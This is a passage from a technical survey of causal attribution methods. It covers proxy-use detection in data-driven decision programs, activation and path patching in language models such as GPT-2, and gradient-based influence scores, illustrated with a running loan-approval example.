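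Later work applies the idea to other kinds of data. *Reducing confounding bias in predicate-level statistical debugging metrics* (2012) extends it from statements to predicates, the true-or-false conditions in a program. Küçük and colleagues (2021) combine the outcomes of such conditions with the values of variables. *Causal Program Dependence Analysis* (2021) estimates how strongly one part of a program depends on another, using a causal structure inferred from recorded runs.

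The correction depends on suitable tests. Baah, Podgurski and Harrold, in *Matching Test Cases for Effective Fault Localization*, point out that the tests that run a statement may differ in other ways from those that don't, or may have no close match among them. If the harmless line in our example ran every time the faulty one did, no analysis of the records could tell them apart. Zeller avoids this problem by overwriting values, but each of his results explains one failing run, while a statistical score covers a whole set of tests.

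### Splitting a program in two

An auditor often wants to measure the effect of a real intervention, averaged over many people. *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) develops such a measure to find programs that infer something private about a person and act on it. The paper mentions the US retailer Target, which was criticized in 2012 for using customers' shopping histories to predict who was pregnant and then marketing baby products to them. A rule against using pregnancy status as an input would not prevent this, because the program can compute a substitute for it in an intermediate step.

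The method splits a program p into two parts: p₁, the intermediate computation whose influence is being measured, and p₂, the rest of the program with a blank where p₁ was. Filling the blank with p₁ gives back the original program. For the income check under rule A, p₁ is the check itself and p₂ is "approve if the blank is 1 or the applicant passes the collateral check".

To measure the influence of p₁, we draw two people at random from the population. We run the program on the first person as normal, then run it again on the same person but fill the blank with the value that p₁ gives for the second person. The influence is the probability that the two decisions differ:

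$$\iota(p_1,p_2)=\Pr\big[\,p_2(X,\,p_1(X))\neq p_2(X,\,p_1(X'))\,\big]$$

where $X$ is the first person's data and $X'$ is the second person's. This is Quantitative Input Influence applied to a step in place of an input.

Under rule A, this gives the same scores as before, 1/4 for `m1` and 0 for the log entry. Under rule B, the scores are also 1/4 and 0, but the income check matters only if the first applicant passed the collateral check. We can also take the whole program as p₁, which leaves only the blank as p₂. Each rule gives one outcome to three-quarters of applicants and the other to a quarter, so two random applicants get different decisions with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8. A step can therefore have an influence well below 1 even if it completely determines the decision.

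`m1` has the same influence, 1/4, under both rules, but its effect on an applicant who passed both checks differs. Redrawing that applicant's `m1` never changes the decision under rule A and reverses it half the time under rule B. The influence is an average over everyone who might apply, so it can't be used to determine what mattered for a particular applicant.

Redrawing a step is also different from redrawing the data it reads. If the program used income both in the income check and to set a limit on the loan size, a new income would change both, while a new value for p₁ would change only what depends on the check.

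### When a step is a proxy

Influence alone doesn't reveal that a step stands in for pregnancy. Datta and colleagues therefore add a measure of association between the value of the step, X, and the protected attribute, Z:

$$d(X,Z)=1-\frac{H(X\mid Z)+H(Z\mid X)}{H(X,Z)}$$

Here $H(X\mid Z)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, that remains about X once we know Z, and $H(X,Z)$ is the uncertainty about the pair. The measure, *normalised mutual information*, is 1 if each value determines the other and 0 if they are independent. Relabelling the values doesn't change the score, so a step that returns 0 for every pregnant customer and 1 for everyone else still scores 1.

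Suppose each customer buys one of four equally popular products. Pregnant customers buy vitamins or unscented lotion, while the others buy alcohol or camping gear. We can score several steps that a retailer's program might compute.

| Value of the step | Association with pregnancy |
|---|---|
| whether the customer bought vitamins or lotion | 1 |
| which of the four products the customer bought | 1/2 |
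| whether the customer bought vitamins or alcohol | 0 |

The exact product reveals whether the customer is pregnant, but a pregnant customer could have bought either of two products, so the score falls to 1/2. Datta and colleagues require prediction in both directions because a large enough set of inputs can predict almost any attribute. A one-way test would therefore flag nearly every trained model. If only the last digit of a ZIP code is associated with race, their definition flags a step that uses this digit, not the whole code.

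A program has (ε, δ)-*proxy use* of Z if we can split it so that p₁ has an association of at least ε with Z and an influence above δ. (The formal definition in the paper mistakenly asks for the association of the whole program p. The qualitative definition before it and the detection algorithm both use p₁.)

The most instructive example is a retailer that tries to hide that it is targeting pregnant customers. It shows advertisements for baby products to pregnant customers who look at advertisements and to customers who are not pregnant and never look at them. Suppose half of the pregnant customers and half of the other customers look at advertisements.

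| Bought vitamins or lotion | Looks at advertisements | Program shows the advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| no | yes | no |
| no | no | yes |

Half the pregnant customers and half the others get the advertisement, so comparing outcomes shows no link with pregnancy. Yet only pregnant people see it. Let p₁ be the purchase condition, whose association with pregnancy is 1. Changing the value of p₁ reverses the decision for every customer, and a random redraw changes that value half the time, so its influence is 1/2. Anyone who can inspect the program can easily see this, but it is hard to detect from outside.

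*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) describes a bank that does the same with home loans. It approves people from mostly white ZIP codes who want a loan, and people from mostly black ZIP codes who have shown little interest and would probably turn one down.

### Why the answer depends on how the program is written

It would be convenient if the verdict depended only on which decisions a program makes. Then nobody could change it by rewriting the code. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition of this kind can satisfy four requirements that all seem reasonable:

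- If the protected attribute is an input and it affects the output, the model has proxy use.
- If a model has proxy use and we replace one of its inputs with a calculation from the others that always gives the same value, it still has proxy use.
- Adding or removing an input that has no effect on the output makes no difference to the verdict.
- If the inputs are independent of the protected attribute, the model does not have proxy use.

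The proof needs only three bits. Let X and Z be independent coin tosses, where Z is the protected attribute, and let Y = X ⊕ Z, where ⊕ is exclusive or, so Y is 1 when exactly one of X and Z is 1. Any two of the three bits are independent.

A model that outputs Y ⊕ Z has proxy use by the first requirement, because it reads Z and Z affects the output. By the third requirement, adding X as an unused input doesn't change this. Y always equals X ⊕ Z, so by the second requirement the model still has proxy use if we replace Y with X ⊕ Z. The model now computes X ⊕ Z ⊕ Z, which equals X because the two Zs cancel. Z no longer affects the output, so we can remove it from the inputs without changing whether the model has proxy use. But the remaining model outputs X, which is independent of Z, so by the fourth requirement it cannot have proxy use.

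The contradiction arises because the influence of Z disappears when we look only at the function the program computes. Datta and colleagues therefore apply their definition to the text of the program. The programs (X ⊕ Z) ⊕ Z and X return the same answer for every person, but only the first has proxy use, because overwriting only its last Z changes the output.

The lending program has a less artificial version of this problem. A lender could replace both checks with one large table that lists a decision for every combination of income and collateral. The table would give the same decisions as rule A, but it would have no income check to overwrite. This is acceptable if we want to know how a particular program reaches its decisions, since the table reaches them differently. It is less satisfactory for a regulator who wants to know whether a lender treats people fairly, because the lender chooses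 how to write the program. Datta and colleagues assume that the company being audited isn't trying to evade detection.

### Finding and removing proxies

The detection algorithm goes through every expression in the program, and if an expression occurs several times, it considers every combination of those occurrences. It replaces each choice with a blank, computes the association and the influence, and reports the split if both are high enough. The report identifies a particular piece of code, which the researchers call a *witness*. They prove that the algorithm finds every case of proxy use that their definition covers, given the ways of splitting a program that they allow.

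A person then decides whether each witness is acceptable. If it isn't, the repair algorithm tries replacing the suspect expression, or expressions inside or next to it, with constants. Of the replacements that bring the association or the influence below the threshold, it picks the one that reduces accuracy least, then searches the program again. At least one replacement always qualifies, because replacing the whole suspect expression with a constant is enough. The process always ends, because each repair makes the program smaller. In the masked advertising program, we could set the purchase condition permanently to "yes". The retailer would then show the advertisement to everyone who looks at advertisements, and the decision would change for half its customers.

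Datta and colleagues tried this on models trained on four real datasets, in each case without the protected attribute as an input.

| Model predicts | Protected attribute | Proxy found |
|---|---|---|
| income (about 48,000 US adults) | marital status | relationship status |
| contraceptive use (Indonesian women) | religion | low education |
| poor school grades (about 700 Portuguese students) | alcohol use | little time spent studying |
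| interest in credit cards (about 10,000 US families) | health status | number of children in one model, low income in another |

The income model is the best argument for looking inside a program. Relationship status was little more than a detailed version of marital status, so it was deleted and the model was retrained. The new model's predictions had little association with marital status, but one of its steps, which combined age of 31 or under, sex and a limit on capital losses, still had an association of 0.1 with marital status and an influence of 0.1 on the predictions. Deleting those inputs as well might have damaged the model, whereas the repair algorithm removed the step and left most of the decision tree unchanged.

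An association of 0.1 is fairly weak, although the researchers call this step a relatively strong case of proxy use. Two yes-or-no values, each evenly split, would have an association of 0.1 if they agreed about three-quarters of the time. An influence of 0.1 means redrawing the step's value would change one prediction in ten.

In the contraception model, the algorithm reported a step that combined education, number of children and age. The education condition alone was even more closely associated with religion than the whole step, and nearly as influential. In the student model, the reported step combined study time with the father's education, but study time alone accounted for most of it. The researchers judged the use of study time acceptable because it is clearly relevant to grades. They would have been more concerned if the father's education had been the proxy for drinking.

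They also planted a proxy in a decision tree that predicts grades by inserting, at random places, a second tree that predicts alcohol use. The algorithm found it every time, as the proof guarantees. The share of predictions that stayed the same after repair fell roughly linearly as the planted proxy's influence rose, so removing a proxy with little influence changed few predictions.

### What the method leaves open

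The number of ways to split a program can be very large. A decision tree has few, but in a linear model any subset of the terms could be the proxy, so the number of candidates doubles with each additional term. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018) avoid checking every subset in linear regression by letting a proxy include any fraction of a term. Finding proxies then becomes a standard optimisation problem that computers can solve efficiently. Their paper also extends the method to cases where the law permits the use of a particular input as a business necessity.

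For other models, a proxy can go undetected if the program spreads it across many expressions. Each expression may have too little influence to reach the threshold, even if their combined influence is large. Datta and colleagues solve this problem only when the expressions are terms of the same sum, because their software can regroup those terms in any order. Allowing arbitrary collections of expressions would catch more proxies but make the search much larger.

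The auditor also needs data about the protected attribute, which a company may never have collected. For example, to check that a retailer isn't inferring which customers are pregnant, the auditor may have to infer this too. Datta and colleagues think this is justified because the auditor uses the information for a different purpose.

Neither number determines whether using a proxy is wrong. Datta and colleagues note that US law doesn't treat hairstyle as a proxy for race, even when the two are highly correlated, because people choose their hairstyles. They also note that business necessity can excuse the use of proxies that people don't choose. They leave the decision about whether a use is wrong to a "normative judgement oracle", which in practice means a compliance team with legal and ethical expertise. In their own experiments, the researchers filled this role themselves. Setting the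 thresholds for ε and δ also requires judgement, and the researchers suggest starting with the steps that score highest on both.

Their software covers decision trees, random forests, rule lists and linear models. A deep neural network can be written in the same simple programming language, but the program would be too large to search. They expected such models to need new ways of grouping computations into steps.

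## What does swapping an activation between two runs measure?

Datta and colleagues search a decision tree for proxies by trying every way of splitting it in two. A language model has far too many steps for that, so researchers who study neural networks usually start with parts that the architecture already provides, such as layers and attention heads. In a method called *activation patching*, they then copy the values of these parts between two runs, much as Zeller did with GCC.

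Suppose we want to know which parts of a model matter when it completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure roughly as follows:

1. Choose a second prompt that differs in one respect, such as "The Louvre is in", which should produce "Paris".
2. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
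3. Run the Colosseum prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with its stored value from the Louvre run. Everything later in the network runs as normal on the altered value.
4. Compare the scores of "Rome" and "Paris" with their scores in the unaltered run.
5. Repeat for every other component of interest.

The two prompts share their language, grammar and topic, so the swap only tests how the model uses the difference between them. For example, a component that encodes that the answer should be a place has about the same activation in both runs, so swapping that activation changes little, however much the model depends on it.

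Swapping a single activation sometimes changes the model's answer. Lincroft and colleagues took the layer 20 vector at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower and put it into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". The model then answered "Paris".

### Noising and denoising

An experimenter can copy values in either direction, and the direction affects what the result means. Let $a$ be the clean input, which produces the behaviour under study, and $a'$ the corrupted input, which doesn't. $M(a)$ is the value of component M on the clean input, and $Y(a)$ is the quantity of interest. If the model runs on the clean input but M receives its corrupted value, the result is $Y(a, M(a'))$. We can then define three effects:

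$$\text{total effect} = Y(a) - Y(a')$$

$$\text{noising effect} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a'))$$

$$\text{denoising effect} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a')$$

The total effect is how much the behaviour changes when we change the whole input. The noising effect is how much of the behaviour disappears when we damage one component of a clean run, and the denoising effect is how much returns when we repair one component of a corrupted run.

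In the lending program, the clean input is the applicant who passes both checks and the corrupted input is the one who fails both. The total effect on approval is 1 under either rule. To noise `m1`, we set it to 0 for the applicant who passes both checks. Rule A still approves the loan because `m2` is 1, so the noising effect is 0. To denoise `m1`, we set it to 1 for the applicant who fails both checks. Rule A now approves the loan, so the denoising effect is 1. Under rule B, the noising effect is 1 and the denoising effect is 0.

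| Component | Rule A (OR): noising | Rule A (OR): denoising | Rule B (AND): noising | Rule B (AND): denoising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `m1` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `m2` | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `m3` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the approval itself | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Heimersheim and Nanda, who work through the same two gates, describe noising as a test of whether a component is necessary to maintain the behaviour, and denoising as a test of whether it is sufficient to restore it. Passing the income check is sufficient but not necessary under rule A, and necessary but not sufficient under rule B. We can therefore tell the two rules apart by measuring both effects, which we could not do from the record of the successful applicant's run.

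Someone would conclude that neither check mattered under rule A if they only noised the components, or under rule B if they only denoised them. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore proposes combining noising and denoising to recover complete gates.

Denoising also tends to give high scores to late components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" in two steps. An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer reads both words there and raises the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, noising shows that the head, the neuron and both input words are all necessary. But denoising restores the answer only when the experimenter patches the neuron, because its clean value already includes the results of all the earlier steps. Patching the head alone leaves "Peace" missing. A high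 denoising effect therefore shows that the necessary information has reached a component, but the model may have combined that information earlier.

### Two meanings of "natural indirect effect"

These effects come from causal mediation analysis, which separates the routes by which a treatment affects an outcome. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) explain it in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* with an example from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A drug acts on a disease directly, but it also gives some patients headaches, and the aspirin they take for the headaches affects the disease too. Aspirin is the *mediator*, and the part of the drug's effect that goes through it is the indirect effect. In a neural network, the change of input corresponds to the drug, and the component corresponds to the aspirin.

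*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard name for this quantity, "natural indirect effect", has two meanings. Pearl uses it for the effect of giving an untreated patient the aspirin they would have taken if treated. The epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele calls that the "pure indirect effect" and uses "natural indirect effect" for the difference that the extra aspirin makes to a patient who does take the drug. If the clean input counts as the treatment, Pearl's quantity is the denoising effect and VanderWeele's is the noising effect. If the corrupted input counts as the treatment, they swap places and change sign. So anyone who reads "natural indirect effect" in an interpretability paper has to check which run received the copied value.

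### Gender bias in GPT-2

Vig and colleagues used mediation analysis to study gender bias in GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. In their worked example, the model continues "The nurse said that" with "she" 22.4% of the time and "he" 3.1% of the time. They measure bias by the ratio of "he" to "she", which is about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. They define the total effect as the proportional change in the ratio, about 93.

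To find the effect through one neuron, they kept "nurse" in the prompt, set the neuron to its value from the "man" run, and measured the change in the ratio. This is noising, because the "nurse" prompt is the one that shows the bias, but they use Pearl's name for it. They repeated this for 2,873 prompts made from 17 sentence templates and 169 professions. For attention heads, they used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". The altered prompt replaced "she" with "he".

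A small part of the model accounted for most of the bias. In GPT-2 small, patching 10 of the 144 heads had as much effect as patching all the heads, and patching about 4% of the neurons had as much effect as patching all the neurons. The important heads were mostly in the middle layers, while most of the important neurons were in the word embeddings and the first layer. These figures understate how much the rest of the model was involved, because many of the other heads and neurons reduced the effect, so patching everything didn't produce the largest possible effect.

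Vig and colleagues also tested whether the effects of patching components one at a time add up to the effect of patching them all together. For attention heads, the sum was within about 11% of the joint effect. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the individual effects added up to 4.0, but patching all the neurons together had an effect of 112.3. Vig and colleagues conclude that neurons amplify one another.

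A ratio can produce a gap like this even if the neurons act independently. Suppose each of 100 neurons multiplies the ratio by 1.05. Each has an effect of 0.05, so their separate effects add up to 5, but together they multiply the ratio by about 131, which is an effect of about 130. Vig and colleagues report that their results held up under other measures of bias, so the use of a ratio may not fully explain the gap.

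### Where a model recalls facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used denoising to study how GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) recalls facts. Given "The Space Needle is in downtown", the model should answer "Seattle". They ran this prompt normally, then ran it again with random noise added to the vectors for "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving that answer. In a third run they kept the noise but restored one internal vector to its value from the first run, and measured how much of the probability of "Seattle" came back. Few researchers still corrupt prompts with noise, partly because it doesn't always remove the information.

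Across 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, raised it by 8.7 points. This effect in the middle of the network, long before the answer, was the new finding. Restoring vectors near the end of the network, at the last word of the prompt, also had large effects, which was expected because the model produces its answer from those vectors.

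The restored vector contains everything earlier layers have added to it, so its effect doesn't show whether MLP or attention layers were responsible. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLP and attention layers separately. At the subject's last token, the effect peaked at 6.6 points for MLP layers and 1.6 for attention layers.

They also restored whole vectors again while holding that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while those in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention layers fixed made no comparable difference. So the early vectors seem to matter mainly because the MLPs in the middle layers use them as input.

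Meng and colleagues conclude that these MLPs look up facts about the subject, and that attention later carries the result to the end of the prompt. The restoration experiment shows that a clean vector is enough to bring back part of the answer, but not that an undamaged run depends on that vector. Meng and colleagues also rewrote individual facts by editing a middle MLP layer. There is a separate dispute over whether this kind of localisation is a good guide to where to edit.

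### Changing only one connection

Overwriting a component changes the input of everything that reads it, which can hide how the components are connected. In one model, a head might affect the answer only through a later head that reads its output. In another, the head might affect the answer directly, while the later head reads its output to strengthen or weaken that signal. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that these two arrangements look the same under ordinary activation patching.

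*Path patching* separates the effects of different paths by changing only what one component sends to another. In the lending program, both the log entry and the approval line read `m1`. If we send a 0 to the log entry but let the approval line read the real `m1`, the applicant still gets the loan. If we send a 0 only to the approval line, the applicant loses the loan under rule B. Janzing and Balduzzi's team cut arrows similarly, but fed the receiving end random values instead of a value from one chosen run.

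Heads in a transformer don't have separate wires between them, because they all write to the residual stream. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced a way around this that takes four runs. To measure the connection from a sending head to a receiving head, they:

1. run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted prompt, and store the activations;
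2. run the clean prompt again with the sender's output corrupted and every other head's output held at its clean value, and record what the receiver would read;
3. run the clean prompt a last time, give the receiver this recorded input, and let everything after it run normally.

The change in the quantity of interest then comes from what the sender passes to the receiver without going through any other head. This signal can still pass through MLPs, which recompute as usual. If the receiver is the final vector, from which the model computes its scores, the change is the sender's direct effect on the answer.

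### Completing a sentence with the right name

Wang and colleagues developed the method to study how GPT-2 small finishes a sentence like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The answer should be "Mary", the name that appears only once. They measured the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. Their corrupted prompts were the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice.

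They worked backwards, starting with the heads that affect the answer directly, then looking for the heads that influence those, and so on. This produced a circuit of 26 heads, which they sorted into seven groups.

| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | signal at the second "John" that the name has appeared before, and where |
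| Induction heads | 4 | send a similar signal, using what the previous token heads copied |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | use these signals to turn the name movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name mover heads | 3 | attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | take over the copying if an experimenter removes the name movers |

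(S stands for the subject of the second clause, here John.)

Other evidence besides path patching supports these roles. For instance, Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover would write if it attended entirely to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

They also used ordinary activation patching to find out what information the S-inhibition heads pass on. This could be the repeated name itself ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the name in this place"). To separate the two, they took the heads' outputs from sentences in which the name, the position, or both had changed, and put them into the original run. The table gives the resulting difference between the scores of the right name and the wrong one.

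| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| an unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| the other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Both signals affect the model's choice of name, but position has the larger effect. Reversing the position signal is enough to make the model favour the wrong name, while changing the name signal alone never does this. A single corrupted prompt with everything changed would have shown that these heads affect the choice, but would not have separated the effects of the two signals.

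To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside it with its average activation, and the circuit kept 87% of the original difference between the names. But this test can miss gaps in the circuit. They also removed the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. For some sets of heads, found by a targeted search, the two then differed by as much as 3.09, almost the size of the whole effect. Their account also leaves out the MLPs, which they didn't patch.

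The circuit's heads rely on only one name being repeated, which suggests that repeating both could cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names appeared twice, the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. Inserting another mention of John instead lowered the error rate to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have thought of repeating both names without knowing about the circuit.

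### Testing an explanation made of many paths

Path patching can also test a whole explanation at once. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend it to any set of paths from input to output. For example, a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add to a running sum computes

$$x + f_0(x) + f_1\big(x + f_0(x)\big)$$

The input $x$ appears four times, once for each path through the network. To test an explanation in which only some of these paths matter, we can give the clean input to those paths and another input to the rest. If the explanation is right, the output should stay the same. The *proportion explained* is 100% if the output doesn't change, and 0% if it changes as much as it would under a baseline explanation.

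They tried this on *induction*, the tendency of language models to repeat sequences they have already seen. If a text contains "Nathan", split into "N" and "athan", and later another "N", GPT-2 predicts "athan". In the standard account, one head marks each token with the token before it. At the second "N", an induction head in a later layer attends to the token marked "N", which is "athan", and copies it. So the induction head depends on information about the current token, the marks left by the earlier head, and the token to copy.

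Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this account in a small model with two layers of attention and no MLPs. Their baseline was the claim that the induction heads don't matter.

| Part of the account | Original version | Version with extra paths |
|---|---|---|
| which token to copy | 64.1% | 86.2% |
| what the current token is | 48.7% | 72.6% |
| which token came before | about 53% | 55.8% |
| all three together | 28.2% | 48.6% |

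The extra paths mostly allow for heads in the first layer that pass on a transformed copy of a token. Even with these paths, the account explains only about half of what the induction heads do. This shows that an explanation like the ones in this section can name the right heads and still leave out much of what passes between them.

Choosing paths by hand takes a lot of work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) automates the search by starting at the output, patching each incoming connection, keeping those that matter, and repeating the process for the components they come from.

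### Patching in newer models

Vaidyanathan and colleagues report that noising is now the usual choice for ranking components. To measure how much the choice matters, they ranked attention heads by their noising and denoising effects on five tasks, in models that included GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. In GPT-2 small, the two rankings were almost identical (a rank correlation of 0.996) on a grammar task whose prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. On the name-completion task with unrelated names as the corruption, the correlation was only 0.509, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. One of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small had the largest denoising effect of all 144 heads (2.575) but only the twelfth-largest noising effect (0.294). The two effects differ because a head's effect depends on the state of the rest of the model.

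Researchers also patch models that control robots. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) studied two such models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, which produce movements from camera images and a written instruction. They took 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and corrupted the instructions in five ways, for example by reversing "left" and "right", naming an object that wasn't there, or deleting the instruction. They then replaced one layer's activation in the corrupted run with the one from the run with the original instruction, and measured how much this changed the error between the model's movement and the recorded one.

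In GR00T N1.7, the early layers had the largest effects, especially when the instruction gave the wrong direction. Naming an absent object had about as much effect as replacing a noun with a synonym, which suggests that the model's movements depend little on which object the instruction names. Every movement was compared with the original demonstration, so the results show that the words influence the movement, but not that the robot would follow a different instruction correctly.

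Measuring the effect of a swap requires a separate run of the model for each layer and position. Wulff and Cangelosi therefore estimated most of the effects from gradients and swapped activations in only some layers to check the estimates. The estimates closely matched the measured effects in GR00T N1.7 but were almost unrelated to them in π0.5.

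## What do gradient-based scores measure?

Patching every component in its own run soon becomes impractical for parts smaller than a layer, because there are too many of them. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a single 1,024-token prompt.

Gradients take less computation than patching. The *gradient* of the quantity of interest with respect to an activation is the rate at which the quantity changes when that activation rises slightly. One *backward pass*, which works from the output back towards the input, gives this rate for every activation at once. But the gradient describes the effect of a tiny change, whereas patching replaces an activation with a value that may be far from the original.

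### Influence as an average slope

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, define a neuron's influence as its slope, averaged over a chosen set of inputs. (The team includes Datta and Sen, who had earlier developed Quantitative Input Influence.) They cut the network at some layer. The earlier part, $h$, turns an input $x$ into a list of activations $z$, and the later part, $g$, turns that list into the quantity of interest. The influence of neuron $j$ is

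$$\chi_j = \int \frac{\partial g}{\partial z_j}\bigg|_{h(x)} P(x)\,dx$$

where $P$ is the *distribution of interest*. This can be a single image, all images of cats or a whole dataset, depending on whether we are asking about one decision, one category or the model in general. The quantity of interest can be a comparison, such as an image classifier's score for "sports car" minus its score for "convertible". When Leino and colleagues used this comparison, the most influential unit in one layer usually responded to the top of the car.

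The lending program works with zeros and ones, which have no slopes, so we have to write its rules as formulas. Rule A becomes m1 + m2 − m1·m2, and rule B becomes m1·m2. The table also includes the lender that approves applicants who pass exactly one check.

| Rule | Slope for `m1` | If the applicant failed collateral | If the applicant passed collateral | Average slope | Chance that redrawing `m1` reverses the decision |
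|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: m1 + m2 − m1·m2 | 1 − m2 | 1 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| B: m1·m2 | m2 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Exactly one: m1 + m2 − 2·m1·m2 | 1 − 2·m2 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1/2 |

Under rules A and B, the average slope is twice the chance of a reversal, because a random redraw leaves `m1` unchanged half the time. Under the third rule, passing the income check helps half the applicants and hurts the other half, so the slopes cancel and `m1` scores 0, even though every decision depends on it. We can avoid this by averaging only over applicants who failed the collateral check, or by averaging the absolute values of the slopes. But the first requires knowing which groups to separate, and the second no longer shows whether a step helps or hurts.

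The slopes also depend on values that never occur. Since 1² = 1 and 0² = 0, we could replace `m1` with `m1`² in the formula for rule A without changing any decision. The slope for `m1` would then be 2·`m1`·(1 − `m2`). An applicant who failed both checks would get a slope of 0, although passing the income check would have got them the loan. This is less of a problem in a network, because a neuron's activation varies continuously. But a small change to one activation can still produce a combination of activations that no real input would.

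### What the axioms establish

Leino and colleagues justify their measure with five axioms:

- If the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, each input's influence is its weight.
- If an input has the same slope in two models at every point that the distribution of interest can produce, it has the same influence in both.
- The influence over a mixture of populations is the weighted average of the influences in each.
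- A neuron's influence doesn't depend on how we cut the network, as long as the neuron computes the same value and the output depends on that value in the same way.
- If the other inputs determine an input exactly, and we replace it with a neuron that computes its value from them, the neuron has the influence that the input had.

Only one measure satisfies all five. To see why, start with a single input and suppose the model's slope there is s. A linear model with weight s has influence s by the first axiom, and our model has the same slope at that point, so the second axiom gives it influence s too. Any population is a mixture of single inputs, so the third axiom makes its influence the average slope. To extend this to a neuron, we cut the network so that the later part receives all the original inputs plus the neuron's value. The fourth axiom allows this cut, and the fifth lets us treat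 the neuron as one more input. (The theorem for neurons mentions only the last two axioms, but its proof needs the others. A measure that gave everything a score of 0 would satisfy those two.)

This theorem identifies the right way to average slopes, but it gives no reason to prefer slopes to interventions, because its second axiom assumes that only slopes matter. That axiom excludes patching and Quantitative Input Influence, which compare a model's outputs at two separate values.

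The measure can still depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs, although Leino and colleagues say the second axiom prevents this. Suppose one lender's program bases approval on `m1` and another's bases it on `m3`, a copy of `m1`. The two programs agree about every real applicant, but the slope for `m1` is 1 in the first and 0 in the second, because the slope describes an applicant whose `m1` has changed while `m3` has not. The slope is useful for finding out which value a program reads, but it has the same drawback as redrawing correlated inputs.

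### Finding the neurons for one category

Leino and colleagues tested the measure on VGG16, a network that sorts photographs into categories. For each of five categories, they ranked the 4,096 neurons in one layer by their influence on the category's score, averaged over images of that category. They kept the neurons with the largest positive and negative influences, set the rest to zero, and used what remained to decide whether an image belonged to the category. For comparison, they built classifiers from the neurons that were most active on the same images. The table gives *recall*, the share of a category's images that each classifier recognised.

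| Category | Original network | Most active neurons | Most influential neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainsaw | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.71 |
| Bonnet | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Park bench | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Sloth bear | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Pelican | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.95 |

*Precision*, the share of images assigned to a category that belong there, was 1.0 in every case, so the higher recall didn't come from wrongly labelling other images as chainsaws. The best influence-based classifiers used less than a quarter of the neurons, and as few as 1% were enough to match the original network. Classifiers built from the most active neurons recognised nothing with about 1% of the neurons and needed at least half to match the original network.

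This is good evidence that activity is a poor guide to importance. A neuron can be active on pictures of chainsaws because it is active on most pictures, or because it supports another category. However, the researchers tried many combinations of neurons and kept the one with the highest recall, which tends to overstate the recall of both kinds of classifier. The result also doesn't show that the original network relies on only these neurons. Removing the others may have helped because some of them pushed the network's output toward a different category.

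### When the slope is flat

A lender could also carry out rule A by counting. If x is the number of checks an applicant passes, the decision is

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\,1-x)$$

The decision rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and stays at 1 for larger x. The applicant who passed both checks has x = 2, where the slope is 0. A score of 0 is right for either check alone, because the applicant would still get the loan without it, but wrong for x, because lowering x to 0 would lead to a denial. This problem is called *saturation*, and it is common in neural networks, where many functions flatten out at high or low values.

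*Integrated gradients* deals with saturation by averaging the slope along the whole path from a baseline, $x'$, to the actual value:

$$(x - x')\int_0^1 f'\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

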